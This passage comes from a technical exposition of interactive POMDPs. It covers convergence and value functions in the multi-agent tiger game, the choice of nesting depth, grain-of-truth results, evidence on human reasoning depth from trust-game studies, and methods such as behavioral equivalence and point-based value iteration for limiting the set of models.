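where ‖·‖ is the largest difference at any belief. When i takes the same action under both guesses, the immediate rewards cancel, and what remains is an average of later differences multiplied by γ. Each backup therefore shrinks the error by at least a factor of γ, and the process converges to a single solution whatever the starting guess. The number of backups needed for an error of at most ε is

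N = ⌈ log(Rmax / (ε(1 − γ))) / log(1/γ) ⌉

where Rmax bounds the size of the rewards. For Rmax = 100, γ = 0.95 and ε = 1, this gives 149 backups, the same number as for a POMDP with those figures. Each backup requires more work, though, because of the larger state space.

The argument works because i solves j's decision problem first, so j's action probabilities for each type stay fixed while i improves its own value function. This requires finite nesting, and the convergence theorem covers only that case. With infinite nesting, a planner can approach the optimal solution but in general cannot compute it exactly.

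The value function also stays piecewise linear and convex. With one step left, the value of an action is Σ bᵢ(is) ERᵢ(is, aᵢ), which is linear in i's belief. For longer horizons, the value of a later belief contains the normalizing constant β, which is 1 divided by the probability of i's observation. The Bellman equation multiplies by that probability, so the two cancel and the expression stays linear. The value function is again the maximum of a set of alpha vectors, but each vector needs an entry for every interactive state.

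The two-step plan "listen, then open the right-hand door if the growl comes from the left, and otherwise listen again" is worth 7.35 if the tiger is on the left and j listens on the first turn. If j opens a door instead, the tiger moves at random and the plan is worth −4.75. With two steps left, a level-0 agent j opens a door only if its belief is below 0.045 or above 0.955. The plan's value is linear in i's belief but can jump when j's belief crosses one of these limits, because j's action changes. A planner that groups similar beliefs of j together can therefore make a large error if a group includes beliefs on both sides of a limit.

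### Comparison with the noise model

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare a level-1 agent with one that uses the noise model described earlier, in which j opens each door with probability 0.1 on every turn. The level-1 agent knows j's frame, including how many turns j has left, but initially knows nothing about j's belief, so it starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

With one step left, the two value functions are identical. Both agents also make the same prediction, because the noise figures come from j's one-step policy. A different prediction would not have mattered, since j's last action cannot affect i's reward.

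With two steps left, the level-1 agent has a higher value function than an agent using the noise model because it accounts for how j's behavior depends on the number of turns remaining. With one turn left, j opens a door if it is 90% sure where the tiger is. With two left, j can still use another growl, so it waits until it is more than 95.5% sure. The level-1 agent therefore expects j to open each door with probability 0.045 on the first turn instead of 0.1, an adjustment the noise model cannot make. Tracking j's beliefs starts to help only at horizon 3.

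The following figures for the two-step game come from working through the value equations, with a player who has no companion included for comparison:

| | Alone | Level-1 I-POMDP | Noise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that another agent opens a door on the first turn | 0 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Belief in "left" above which the player opens the right-hand door at once | 0.981 | 0.969 | 0.955 |
| Expected total reward starting from a belief of 0.9 | 4.93 | 4.06 | 2.99 |

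A value function gives the reward an agent expects according to its own model, so a higher one does not always mean better decisions. At a belief of 0.9, both two-player agents choose the same plan, which is to listen and then open the right-hand door if the growl comes from the left. If j behaves as the level-1 agent predicts, both will earn 4.06 on average, although the noise agent expects less.

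The better model improves the decision only for some beliefs. At a belief of 0.96, the noise agent opens the door immediately, which is worth 4.6, although listening first would be worth 5.4. At 0.63, it plans to listen twice, which is worth −2. The level-1 agent does slightly better, at −1.7, by opening the right-hand door if it hears a growl from the left and no creak. These gains are smaller than one might expect from the distance between the two curves, and they depend on j being the kind of agent that i assumes.

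At horizon 3, the gap between the value functions is wider. The level-1 agent still adjusts for the number of turns j has left, and it can also use what it has learned about j's belief. For example, after i has listened once and heard a growl from the left and no creak, i predicts that j will open the left door with probability 0.009, listen with probability 0.966 and open the right door with probability 0.025, as quoted earlier. The noise model fixes these probabilities at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

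After hearing a growl from the left, the level-1 agent i thinks j is nearly three times as likely to open the right-hand door as the left. The growl suggests that the tiger is on the left, in which case j probably heard it there too. Under the noise model, j is equally likely to open either door, whatever i hears.

These predictions make the level-1 agent more patient. In the three-step policies that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi plot, the noise agent opens a door on the first turn if its belief is below 0.045 or above 0.955. The level-1 agent does so only below 0.029 or above 0.971, because waiting for another growl is more attractive when i expects the tiger to stay where it is. The level-1 agent still expects less reward than an agent acting alone, because accurate predictions do not stop j from opening doors.

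### Why a creak changes the plan

A creak suggests that j has just opened a door. If so, the tiger has moved to a random side, and everything i heard on earlier turns is out of date. The growl that comes with the creak is still useful, because i hears it after the tiger has moved.

Suppose i has three turns left and a belief of 0.93 that the tiger is on the left. It listens and hears a growl from the right. What it should now believe depends on whether it also heard a creak:

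| | Probability that the tiger is on the left |
|---|---|
| Level-1 agent, growl from the right and no creak | 0.69 |
| Level-1 agent, growl from the right and a creak from the right | 0.31 |
| Noise model, with or without a creak | 0.49 |

With no creak, j almost certainly listened, so the earlier evidence for "left" still counts and outweighs one contrary growl. With a creak, the probability that j opened a door rises from 0.09 to about 0.70, so the earlier evidence loses most of its weight and the new growl makes "right" more likely than "left". The creak doesn't prove that j opened a door, because i sometimes hears one when j has only listened.

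The noise model cannot distinguish these cases. It averages over j's possible actions separately in the transition and observation functions, which removes the correlation between hearing a creak and the tiger having moved. Its answer falls between the other two and is wrong in both cases.

Agent i can also use a creak to predict what j will do. If j opened a door on the first turn, its belief about the tiger's location is back at 0.5, so it will listen on the second turn. By the third and last turn it will have heard only one growl, and its belief will be 0.85 or 0.15, neither of which is enough to justify opening a door. As Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out, i can expect j to open no more doors, so the next growl will remain evidence of where the tiger is.

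If i listens again, j also listens, and the second growl also comes from the right, i's probability for "right" rises to about 0.93. Agent i should then open the left-hand door, even though it began the game 93% sure that the tiger was there. If i had heard the same two growls but no creak, its probability for "right" would have been only about 0.71, and it should have listened again on the last turn.

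## How many levels of nesting to use

An I-POMDP planner has to fix the depth of its nested beliefs before it can compute anything. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi give two reasons for choosing a finite depth. The first is that agents with infinitely nested beliefs correspond to functions that no program can compute. The second, stronger reason is that no computable agent can be optimal against every computable opponent.

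### The argument for stopping

The first argument for finite nesting is that the recursion in the belief update ends only when it reaches a model that contains no model of another agent. Infinite nesting has no such model, so the procedure never returns an action.

This is right about the procedure and about most infinite hierarchies, which have no computable counterpart, but some infinite hierarchies are easy to handle. Suppose two tiger players each hear one growl, and it is common knowledge that both started at 0.5 and hear with 85% accuracy. Agent i has a belief about what j heard, a belief about what j thinks i heard, and so on without end. All of these beliefs follow from one table with eight entries, which gives the probability of each combination of tiger position, i's growl and j's growl. Choosing actions is harder. If the game continues, i's best action depends on j's and j's depends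 on i's, and the table doesn't resolve this circular dependence. An equilibrium would resolve it, but there may be several equilibria.

The second argument is about self-reference. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi credit Ken Binmore with pointing out in 1990 that a computable agent may be suboptimal when it interacts with others, and John Nachbar and William Zame with proving it in 1996. They also cite Adam Brandenburger on how this resembles Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem.

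Matching pennies illustrates the argument. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the coins agree, and the mismatcher wins 1 if they differ. Let the matcher's policy be any program P that always halts. The mismatcher can then be a program Q that runs P on the moves so far and plays the opposite of P's choice, so P loses every round. But Q is perfectly predictable, and a matcher that reversed each of P's choices would win every round, so P is very far from optimal against Q.

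P cannot avoid this by simulating Q, because Q simulates P and neither simulation would finish. If P tossed a fair coin, it would win half the rounds on average. Heads and tails would then be equally good for Q, so Q could play heads every time, and a different matcher that also always played heads would again win every round.

The argument shows that no agent can be optimal against all computable opponents. An agent might still do well against the opponents it is likely to meet, but that depends partly on how deeply those opponents reason.

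### What a finite level misses

Suppose that level-0 players of both kinds always show heads, and that every higher-level player responds optimally to an opponent exactly one level below. The results are:

| | Mismatcher 0 (heads) | Mismatcher 1 (tails) | Mismatcher 2 (tails) | Mismatcher 3 (heads) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher 1 (heads) | wins | loses | loses | wins |
| Matcher 2 (tails) | loses | wins | wins | loses |
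| Matcher 3 (tails) | loses | wins | wins | loses |

Each matcher beats the mismatcher one level below it. Against an opponent at its own level or above, the result depends on luck. For example, the level-1 matcher loses to the mismatchers at levels 1 and 2 but beats the one at level 3, which was planning against a more sophisticated opponent.

Extra depth can also hurt. The matchers at levels 2 and 3 lose to a mismatcher who does no reasoning. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi address this by letting an agent consider every level below its own, so a level-3 matcher that keeps seeing heads can work out that its opponent is simple. This doesn't help against opponents at the agent's own level or above, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call finitely nested agents "boundedly optimal" and accept that such agents could fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent.

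Adding levels does not lead to a stable answer here either. As the level rises, the mismatcher's choice cycles through heads, tails, tails, heads, whereas in the game's only equilibrium both players choose each side half the time. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* states more generally that the solution of the infinite hierarchy need not be a Nash equilibrium, although there are known conditions under which it is one.

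In other games, extra levels of nesting eventually add little. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* reports simulations of trade in which a level-1 agent learns to deceive. A level-2 seller responds with broad scepticism and cautious pricing. This limits a level-3 agent so much that its policy resembles the level-1 policy, and the two extra levels of reasoning gain it very little.

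### When the prior leaves out the truth

The level-1 matcher in the table considers only one model of its opponent, a player who always shows heads, so it gives tails probability zero. If the opponent shows tails, Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero, and the matcher cannot compute a new belief.

The absolute continuity condition excludes such cases. Let μ be the true distribution over everything agent i might observe, given how all the agents really behave, and let ν be the distribution that i expects from its prior. The condition is:

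for every event E, if ν(E) = 0 then μ(E) = 0.

Agent i must give positive probability to anything that can actually happen. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that this condition is enough for learning in infinitely repeated games where players know their own payoffs and see one another's moves. If every player satisfies it and responds optimally to its beliefs, the players learn to predict one another, and their play comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. The simplest way to satisfy the condition is to have a prior with a grain of truth, which means it gives some positive weight w to the strategies the others are using. Then ν(E) is at least w · μ(E) for every event E.

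The condition is stricter than it looks because it also covers events that depend on infinitely many turns. Suppose i can see j's actions in a tiger game that never ends. Agent i thinks that j opens a door at random on either 10% or 50% of turns, and considers the two rates equally likely. The true rate is 30%. Every finite sequence of actions is possible under i's prior, but both of i's models give probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 30%, which is certain to occur, so the condition fails.

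Bayes' rule still produces an answer in this case, but it makes i nearly certain of a wrong model. After 100 turns with 30 openings, the odds in favor of the 50% model are more than 1,000 to 1, and i will go on expecting far too many opened doors. If i had given the 30% model a prior probability of 1%, that model would typically have overtaken the 50% model after about 50 turns.

An agent that fails the condition loses a guarantee but may still learn. A fictitious-play agent spreads its prior smoothly over all frequencies, so it too gives probability zero to exactly 30%. Its forecasts still approach 30% because its prior includes models arbitrarily close to the true one.

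Finite nesting makes the problem hard to avoid when both agents are I-POMDP planners. If i is at level l and j is at level m, and each considers only types below its own level, then i's prior can include j's true type only if m is smaller than l, and j's prior can include i's only if l is smaller than m. At least one prior must therefore omit the other agent's true type, and both do if the levels are equal. Absolute continuity could still hold, since it concerns only what the agents can observe and a simpler model might behave just like the real opponent, but the construction doesn't ensure this. Pruning the set of candidate models can also remove the true one.

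### Why I-POMDP agents need not reach an equilibrium

*On the Difficulty of Achieving Equilibrium in Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2006) extended the convergence result from repeated games to partially observable stochastic games. If the agents' initial beliefs satisfy the paper's truth compatibility condition, their behavior reaches a subjective ε-equilibrium in finite time and a subjective equilibrium in the limit. In a subjective equilibrium, each agent's plan is optimal given its beliefs, and its observations agree with those beliefs, though the beliefs can still be wrong about situations that never come up.

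Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz found it hard to demonstrate on a computer how agents reach equilibrium, because they struggled to find initial beliefs that were both natural and compatible with the truth. They take this as evidence against using equilibria to make decisions in partially observable stochastic games.

An I-POMDP agent does not need an equilibrium to act, so in one respect the result supports the framework. But the guarantee that i will learn to predict j depends on the same condition. An agent whose prior does not meet that condition can still choose an action, though its predictions may never become accurate.

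### Agents that can predict one another

One possible fix is to give agent i a larger prior that covers every program j might be running, not only types below i's own level. For this to work when j does the same, each agent's best response must be among the policies the other considers. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

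A small class of policies can contain a best response to every prior over the class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each policy cooperates until some fixed time, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Two players who each play a best response end up either cooperating forever or both defecting from some point on.

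Once the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, it no longer always contains the best response. Cooperating again after a defection can win back a tit-for-tat player, so the best response may be to forgive, which no policy in the original class does. Leike and colleagues consider this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

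Their solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. A query names a program, an input and a number p. The oracle answers 1 if the program outputs 1 with probability above p, and 0 if the program outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. Otherwise, including when the program outputs 1 with probability exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

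Because the oracle can randomize, the trick that Q used in matching pennies no longer leads to a contradiction. A program could query the oracle about which of the program's two possible outputs is more likely, and then produce the other one. Any definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, the program produces each output half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answer.

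Leike and colleagues prove that the class of policies computable with such an oracle includes every ordinary computable policy and the optimal responses to beliefs about the class. They also show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, although nobody running the program can tell how close the current guess is.

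A grain of truth still does not guarantee good play if the agents must also learn what game they are in. In another example from Leike and colleagues, two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing it. One repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the rounds. The other always plays heads and wins one third, although it could win every round. Under each agent's prior, departing from its habit risks zero reward forever, so neither experiments. Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent draws one possible environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. Agents that explore this way converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable multi-agent environment, even if they cannot see one another's actions.

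The 2016 paper also suggested, without proof, that Kalai and Lehrer's original theorem would apply to its agents. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They show that in a known repeated game, players who respond optimally to a sufficiently broad prior over the class eventually play much like an approximate Nash equilibrium, with no artificial exploration.

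Earlier results had suggested that this was impossible. One, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, uses the fact that a rational player in matching pennies randomizes only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. A tiny random change to the payoffs almost always breaks the tie. The players then stop randomizing, and either they fail to predict each other or they pass up an easy win. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, which excludes arbitrary real-valued changes, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal. An I-POMDP agent has no oracle to do this, and under the strict rule described earlier it randomizes only when actions tie, so Foster and Young's objection applies to it.

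The solution's main weakness is that all the players must share the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this is hard to justify for people in general, but suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same oracles to describe agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. It proves that such agents can form consistent predictions of one another, which amounts to theory of mind of infinite order. These agents also treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do, so they can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. An I-POMDP agent i would defect at any level of nesting, because its model fixes the probabilities of j's actions before i chooses, and defecting earns i a higher reward whatever j does. Decision theorists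 have long disputed whether cooperating is rational here, and adding levels of nesting would not settle the dispute.

These results weaken the first argument for stopping, because mutual prediction without a finite limit is mathematically coherent and programs can approximate it. But the approximation's error at any given moment is unknown, so an engineer who needs an action now still has to stop somewhere.

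### The objection from robotics

Krusniak, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* that methods based on I-POMDPs are "fundamentally limited by reasoning at a finite order". Each additional order enlarges the belief space exponentially, so the order stays low in practice. They also note that researchers had tested the sampling methods for I-POMDPs only on simple games with discrete states.

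Their alternative has no belief hierarchy. In one of their test games, a pursuing drone is equally likely to start east or west of an evader, who does not know which. A good plan for the evader is to glance to one side and then flee in the correct direction. The planner keeps a large sample of possible situations, each consisting of a physical state and a recent observation history for every player. It then searches for equilibrium policies that map each player's history to an action. The joint distribution represented by the sample implicitly contains beliefs of every order, as the eight-entry table for the tiger game does, so the planner never has to write them out.

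The equilibrium also resolves the circular dependence between the players' actions, but this relies on the strong assumptions that all the players know the rules and one another's costs, and that they all arrive at the same equilibrium. If an opponent departs from it, the sample may no longer match the real situation. Krusniak and colleagues partly correct for this by conditioning a small share of the sample on what the player has actually observed. They acknowledge that the more a player uses its own observations, the less accurately it represents an opponent who has not seen them.

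An I-POMDP does not require this agreement. It can represent an opponent who has unknown goals or reasons badly, as long as the prior includes such an opponent. The better approach depends on the opponents. The equilibrium method models copies of the same planner more accurately, but a finite hierarchy may be more realistic for opponents who reason to a shallow depth. A planner one level above those opponents would gain nothing from further nesting.

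### How deeply people reason

People seem to be opponents of this kind. *The Flatland Fallacy*, a review of limits on human thinking, concludes from work in behavioral economics that people can rarely reason more than two steps ahead of others. 2012 findings by Adam Goodie, Prashant Doshi and Diana Young also suggest that people reason to a finite and often low depth in strategic games. Hula and colleagues cite an estimate that levels follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of about 1.5, which would put 81% of people at level 2 or below and 93% at level 3 or below. On that estimate, an agent at level 4 that considered all lower levels would cover about 93% of its opponents.

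Most of the evidence from direct use of I-POMDPs comes from the multi-round trust task, which an investor and a trustee play for ten rounds. In each round the investor receives 20 units and sends any part of them to the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns as much of it as it likes. If the investor sends all 20 and the trustee returns half of the 60, both end the round with 30.

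What each player does not know is how much the other dislikes coming out ahead. The model represents this with a guilt parameter α, which Hula and colleagues limit to 0, 0.4 or 1. A player's utility is its payoff minus α times any lead over its partner. A trustee who holds 60 units and returns x of them, up to half, has utility

60(1 − α) − (1 − 2α)x.

Within the current round alone, a trustee gains by returning money if its guilt α is above 0.5 and loses if α is below 0.5. An investor can therefore learn about a trustee's guilt from its repayments.

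A trustee that understands this can exploit it. Even with no guilt, it can return generous amounts early on, wait for the investments to grow and keep the money near the end. Hula and colleagues call this pattern "coaxing to exploitation". It requires both a model of the investor's inferences and a plan covering several rounds. A trustee that plans only for the current round has no use for such a model, so deep and shallow reasoners with short horizons can behave alike.

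Earlier I-POMDP models of the task planned only two rounds ahead because of the computation required. Hula and colleagues used a form of tree search to plan further ahead, and made the planning horizon a fitted parameter that could be 0, 2 or 7 rounds. Agents with a horizon of 7 behaved almost identically to those with a horizon of 9, the longest possible. Hula and colleagues then reanalyzed data from an earlier experiment with the longer horizons and found significant differences in behavior that previous models had missed.

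The lowest level in these studies is −1, a player who does not learn about its partner, so level 0 here corresponds to level 1 in Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's numbering. In this game, a level-0 trustee thinks that nothing it does will change the investor's behavior, so it acts just like a level −1 trustee. A level-1 investor therefore expects the same behavior from the trustee as a level-0 investor does, and makes the same choices. For this reason, Hula and colleagues consider only levels 0 and 2 for investors and 0 and 1 for trustees. Their fits can separate shallower from deeper players within that range, but they cannot show that anyone stops at level 2, because the model includes no deeper levels.

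*Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought* classified 195 investors by depth of thought. With five possible actions in each of ten rounds, random play has a log likelihood of 10 × ln(1/5), or −16.1. The fitted model averaged −11.9, equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of about 0.30 instead of 0.20. A reinforcement-learning model did no better than chance. This moderately supports modelling people as agents who think about their partners. It is weaker evidence about depth, because the researchers fitted several parameters to each player's ten choices, and guilt and prior beliefs also contribute to the fit.

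Later work found that people differ in their planning horizon as well as their level. *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later* fitted a similar model to adults playing ten rounds as investors. Those who had received an early-childhood intervention planned further ahead than the comparison group. For someone designing an I-POMDP agent, the other agent's horizon may therefore matter as much as its level. The horizon is part of the frame, so an I-POMDP agent that gets it wrong will mispredict the other agent at any depth of nesting.

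The trust-task models also assume that each player believes its partner reasons exactly one level below it, but people may be more flexible. Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008), in *Game Theory of Mind*, point out that when everyone's recursion is bounded, a player's best response depends on the opponent's sophistication, which the player therefore has to estimate. Using simulated and real choices in sequential games, they showed that a model can detect whether players make such inferences and measure how sophisticated the players are.

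Assuming a single level for all people and planning one level above it would therefore be risky. People's levels vary, and a planner that overestimates its opponent's level can lose, as the matchers at levels 2 and 3 did against a player who always showed heads. A safer planner gives some prior weight to several levels, including the lowest, and updates those weights as it observes the opponent's behavior. The minimum depth depends on the task. *NestRL* (2026), a method for training robots to work with people, uses level 2 because the robot and the person must adapt to each other. Level 2 is the lowest level at which the robot can model a partner who has beliefs about the robot. At level 1, the modeled partner treats the robot's actions as noise, so the robot cannot foresee that the person will adapt to it.

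## Why exact solutions are costly, and how to shrink the set of models

Before the subject agent, i, can plan for itself, it has to solve a planning problem for every model of the other agent, j, that it considers possible. Even with only one other agent, this takes a lot of computation because of the curse of dimensionality, the curse of history, and the nesting of models inside models, which makes both curses worse. Hoang and Low (2013), in *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, call the nesting the "curse of nested reasoning". One way to reduce the computation is to give i fewer models of j to consider.

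### Three sources of cost

The curse of dimensionality comes from the number of interactive states. The tiger game has two physical states. If i considers 50 possible beliefs for j, there are 100 interactive states, so i's belief is a list of 100 probabilities and every alpha vector has 100 entries instead of two. If j's belief can be any number between 0 and 1, the list is infinite.

The curse of history comes from the number of possible plans. In the two-player tiger game, i has six possible observations: a growl from the left or right, combined with a creak from the left, a creak from the right, or no creak. Three one-step vectors then yield 3 × 3⁶ = 2,187 candidates for two steps, compared with 27 for the lone player. Three steps would yield about 3 × 10²⁰ candidates without pruning.

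The two curses are connected because j has a history too. Whenever j acts and observes something, each belief it might have held can lead to several new ones, and i has to allow for all of them. A longer horizon therefore adds both states and plans to an I-POMDP, whereas it adds only plans to a POMDP.

Nesting multiplies the work. Suppose i is at level l and considers M models of j, each of which contains M models of i one level further down, and so on to level 0. Once the planner has solved the models inside a given model, the other agent's action probabilities are known, and what remains is a POMDP. The total number of POMDPs is

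1 + M + M² + … + Mˡ

The last term dominates, so the total is of order Mˡ. With ten models per level, three levels of nesting give 1,111 problems to solve, and four levels give 11,111.

This count assumes that every model contains its own set of M models. If all the models at one level share the same M models of the level below, a planner can solve each of those once and reuse the solution. The total then falls to 1 + lM problems, or 31 in the example. The drawback is less variety, because every version of j that i considers has the same M possible models of i and differs only in how likely it thinks each one is.

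Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi conclude from the Mˡ count that solving an I-POMDP is PSPACE-hard for a finite horizon, meaning at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, and undecidable for an infinite one. An I-POMDP cannot be easier than this in general, because every POMDP is a level-0 I-POMDP. I-POMDPs can be harder than POMDPs in a way this result does not show, because M itself grows exponentially with the horizon if the planner must include every model that j could come to hold during the interaction.

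### Merging models that behave alike

In most applications, agent i needs j's belief only to predict j's actions. Two models of j are behaviorally equivalent if they prescribe the same action now and the same actions after every possible series of observations. Agent i loses nothing by treating such models as one. Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2006) used this idea in *Exact Solutions of Interactive POMDPs Using Behavioral Equivalence* to turn the infinite set of interactive states into a finite one, which made exact solutions possible.

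The tiger game shows how much this can save. Suppose j is a level-0 player with two turns left, who treats i as noise that opens each door with probability 0.1. Agent j's belief can be any number between 0 and 1, but only five of its 27 possible plans are ever optimal:

| j's belief that the tiger is on the left | j's plan |
|---|---|
| Above 0.955 | Open the right-hand door, then listen |
| 0.642 to 0.955 | Listen, then open the right-hand door after a growl from the left, otherwise listen |
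| 0.358 to 0.642 | Listen twice |
| 0.045 to 0.358 | Listen, then open the left-hand door after a growl from the right, otherwise listen |
| Below 0.045 | Open the left-hand door, then listen |

At each boundary, two plans are worth the same. The plan in the second row is worth 4.93 on average if the tiger starts on the left and −14.43 if it starts on the right, while listening twice always costs 2. The two are equal when

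19.36p − 14.43 = −2, that is, when p = 0.642.

Working through the same equations for other horizons gives three classes with one turn left and seven with three turns left.

Agent i can now replace its density curves over j's belief with one probability for each combination of tiger position and class, which is ten numbers when j has two turns left. If i initially considers every belief of j equally likely, the five classes get probabilities of 0.045, 0.313, 0.284, 0.313 and 0.045.

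Updating is also simpler. If j is in the second class, on its last turn it will open the right-hand door after a growl from the left and listen after a growl from the right. Agent i can look this up in the plan without calculating j's new belief. Agent i can therefore treat j as a small finite-state machine, which leaves i with an ordinary POMDP with a finite number of states.

The merging is exact only if agent i's reward does not depend on j's belief. If i wants j to be well informed, it should prefer j to have a belief of 0.95 rather than 0.65, but the table puts both in the same class. The merged models must also have the same observation function. Two players with the same plan but different hearing will hear a correct growl with different probabilities, so they will follow the branches of the plan at different rates.

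The number of classes can also become very large, because in the worst case every policy tree is optimal at some belief and forms its own class. An agent with three actions and eight observations has 3⁹ = 19,683 two-step trees and about 7 × 10³⁴ three-step trees. The tiger game has few classes because most of its trees are bad plans whatever j believes.

Finally, a planner has to solve j's models to find out which ones can be merged. When j is at level 0 and i knows its frame, one POMDP solution covers every belief, as in the table. When i has a list of models with different frames, exact merging requires solving each frame's problem. Merging therefore shrinks i's own problem but doesn't reduce the work of solving j's.

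### Influence diagrams with a node for models

Much of the later work on equivalence uses interactive dynamic influence diagrams (I-DIDs), which express an I-POMDP as a graph. An ordinary influence diagram has chance nodes for uncertain quantities, decision nodes for choices, utility nodes for rewards, and arrows for the dependencies between them. A dynamic influence diagram repeats this pattern for every time step. An I-DID adds a model node, which holds the candidate models of j. A policy link connects the model node to j's action, and a model update link connects it to the model node for the next step. The graph makes the dependencies explicit, so a solver can avoid calculations involving quantities that do not affect each other.

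Chen, Doshi and Zeng (2015), in *Iterative Online Planning in Multiagent Settings with Limited Model Spaces*, illustrate the model node with two level-0 models of a tiger player, j. One model predicts that j opens the left-hand door, and the other that j listens. In both cases j then hears a growl from the left or the right, so each model leads to two and the next model node contains four. In general, M starting models can grow to as many as M(|Aⱼ||Ωⱼ|)ᵗ after t steps.

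The exact algorithm controls this growth by merging models. At each time step, it solves all the models in the node, keeps one representative of each class of behaviorally equivalent models, and updates each representative for every one of its optimal actions and every possible observation. When it reaches the horizon, it replaces the model nodes with ordinary chance nodes and solves the resulting diagram by standard methods.

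A planner can avoid more work by never creating duplicates. In *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, Zeng and Doshi (2014) update only those models that will lead to distinct behavior at the next step. In the tiger game, each of the five classes in the table has two possible successors, one for each growl. With one turn left, those ten successors can behave in only three ways, so three updated models are enough.

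*Speeding Up Exact Solutions of Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams Using Action Equivalence* (2009) goes further and groups models that prescribe the same action at a single time step, even if their later plans differ. With two turns left, the three middle classes in the table would become one, because they all begin by listening. If each model has a single best action, there are at most as many groups as actions. Models in the same group may prescribe different actions on the next turn, so the update must calculate how the group's probability divides among the new groups.

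To avoid solving every model, a planner has to accept some error. In *Graphical Models for Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi, Zeng and Chen (2009) cluster models that are likely to be behaviorally equivalent and keep a representative selection from the clusters. In the tiger game, this would probably group beliefs of 0.50 and 0.52 together, as it should. Beliefs of 0.95 and 0.96 are even closer, but with two turns left, a player at 0.95 listens while a player at 0.96 opens a door. A planner that kept only one of these models would mispredict a player with the other belief.

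Another method, ε-behavioral equivalence, compares only the first part of each model's plan and the beliefs the model would hold after it. If the partial plans match and the beliefs are within a small distance ε of each other, the planner merges the models. *Approximate Model Equivalence for Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Chandrasekaran, 2010) instead merges models that would look nearly the same to i, given what i can observe. This allows more merging when i's view of j is poor, because differences in j's behavior that do not affect i's observations matter less to i.

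These methods made longer horizons solvable. The early exact and clustering methods solved problems of up to six steps. Chen and colleagues used ε-behavioral equivalence to solve the tiger game for 15 steps in 217 seconds. On a drone reconnaissance problem with 25 physical states and five actions per agent, the same method took 2,973 seconds for six steps and produced no result for eight.

Chen and colleagues' own method, OPIAM, was faster because it kept only a few models in the diagram at a time. It starts with a few models chosen at random from a larger list, such as 5 out of 50. Agent i plans with these models, plays about 100 games against j and infers j's most likely actions. OPIAM then drops the model that fits worst, adds the unused model whose predicted actions are closest to the inferred ones, and plans again. It repeats this process until the weights stabilize. OPIAM took 67 seconds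 for the 15-step tiger game, 106 seconds for six steps of the drone problem and 836 seconds for eight.

These gains depend on playing many games against an opponent whose policy stays the same. Chen and colleagues also tested cases in which even the larger list omitted j's true model. Rewards then rose less steadily and ended lower than when the list included it, but OPIAM still did better than the methods they compared it with. They suggest that a combination of wrong models can partly make up for the missing one.

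### Keeping only the beliefs that j can reach

Interactive point-based value iteration (I-PBVI) also limits the set of models, by assuming that agent j starts with one of a few chosen beliefs. The planner includes only these beliefs and those that can follow from them within the horizon. *Generalized Point Based Value Iteration for Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Perez, 2008) introduced the method. The thesis behind that paper, *Anytime Point Based Approximations for Interactive POMDPs* (Perez Barrenechea, 2007), describes the algorithm in more detail.

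At level 1, the planner picks a finite set of starting beliefs for j, at random unless it has better information. It updates each belief for every action and observation, repeating until the horizon. It pairs each resulting belief with each physical state to form the interactive states, then picks N beliefs for i over them.

After that, it works backwards from the last step, as in point-based value iteration for POMDPs. It solves j's problem approximately to get j's action probabilities, uses them to compute i's alpha vectors, and keeps only the best vector at each of i's N beliefs. It may then add new beliefs by simulating play or by looking for points where the current vectors could have the largest error. At higher levels, the same procedure solves the models inside j's models, down to level 0.

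Keeping N vectors per level limits the total to N(l + 1) for l levels of nesting. This removes much of the curse of history from i's own planning. However, each vector still needs an entry for every interactive state, and the number of interactive states depends on j's history.

Hoang and Low measured this number on a game with ten physical states and three actions per player. They tried two versions, which differed in how many observations each player could receive:

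| Observations per player | Interactive states at horizon 2 | Interactive states at horizon 3 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66,110 | 1,587,010 | 24 times |
| 10 | 102,410 | 3,073,110 | 30 times |

The growth factor is the number of j's actions multiplied by the number of its observations, because each combination can lead j to a different belief. With eight observations, this is 3 × 8 = 24. The figures for horizon 2 are exactly what eleven starting beliefs would produce. For the smaller version, the sum is

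10 × 11 × (1 + 24 + 24²) = 66,110.

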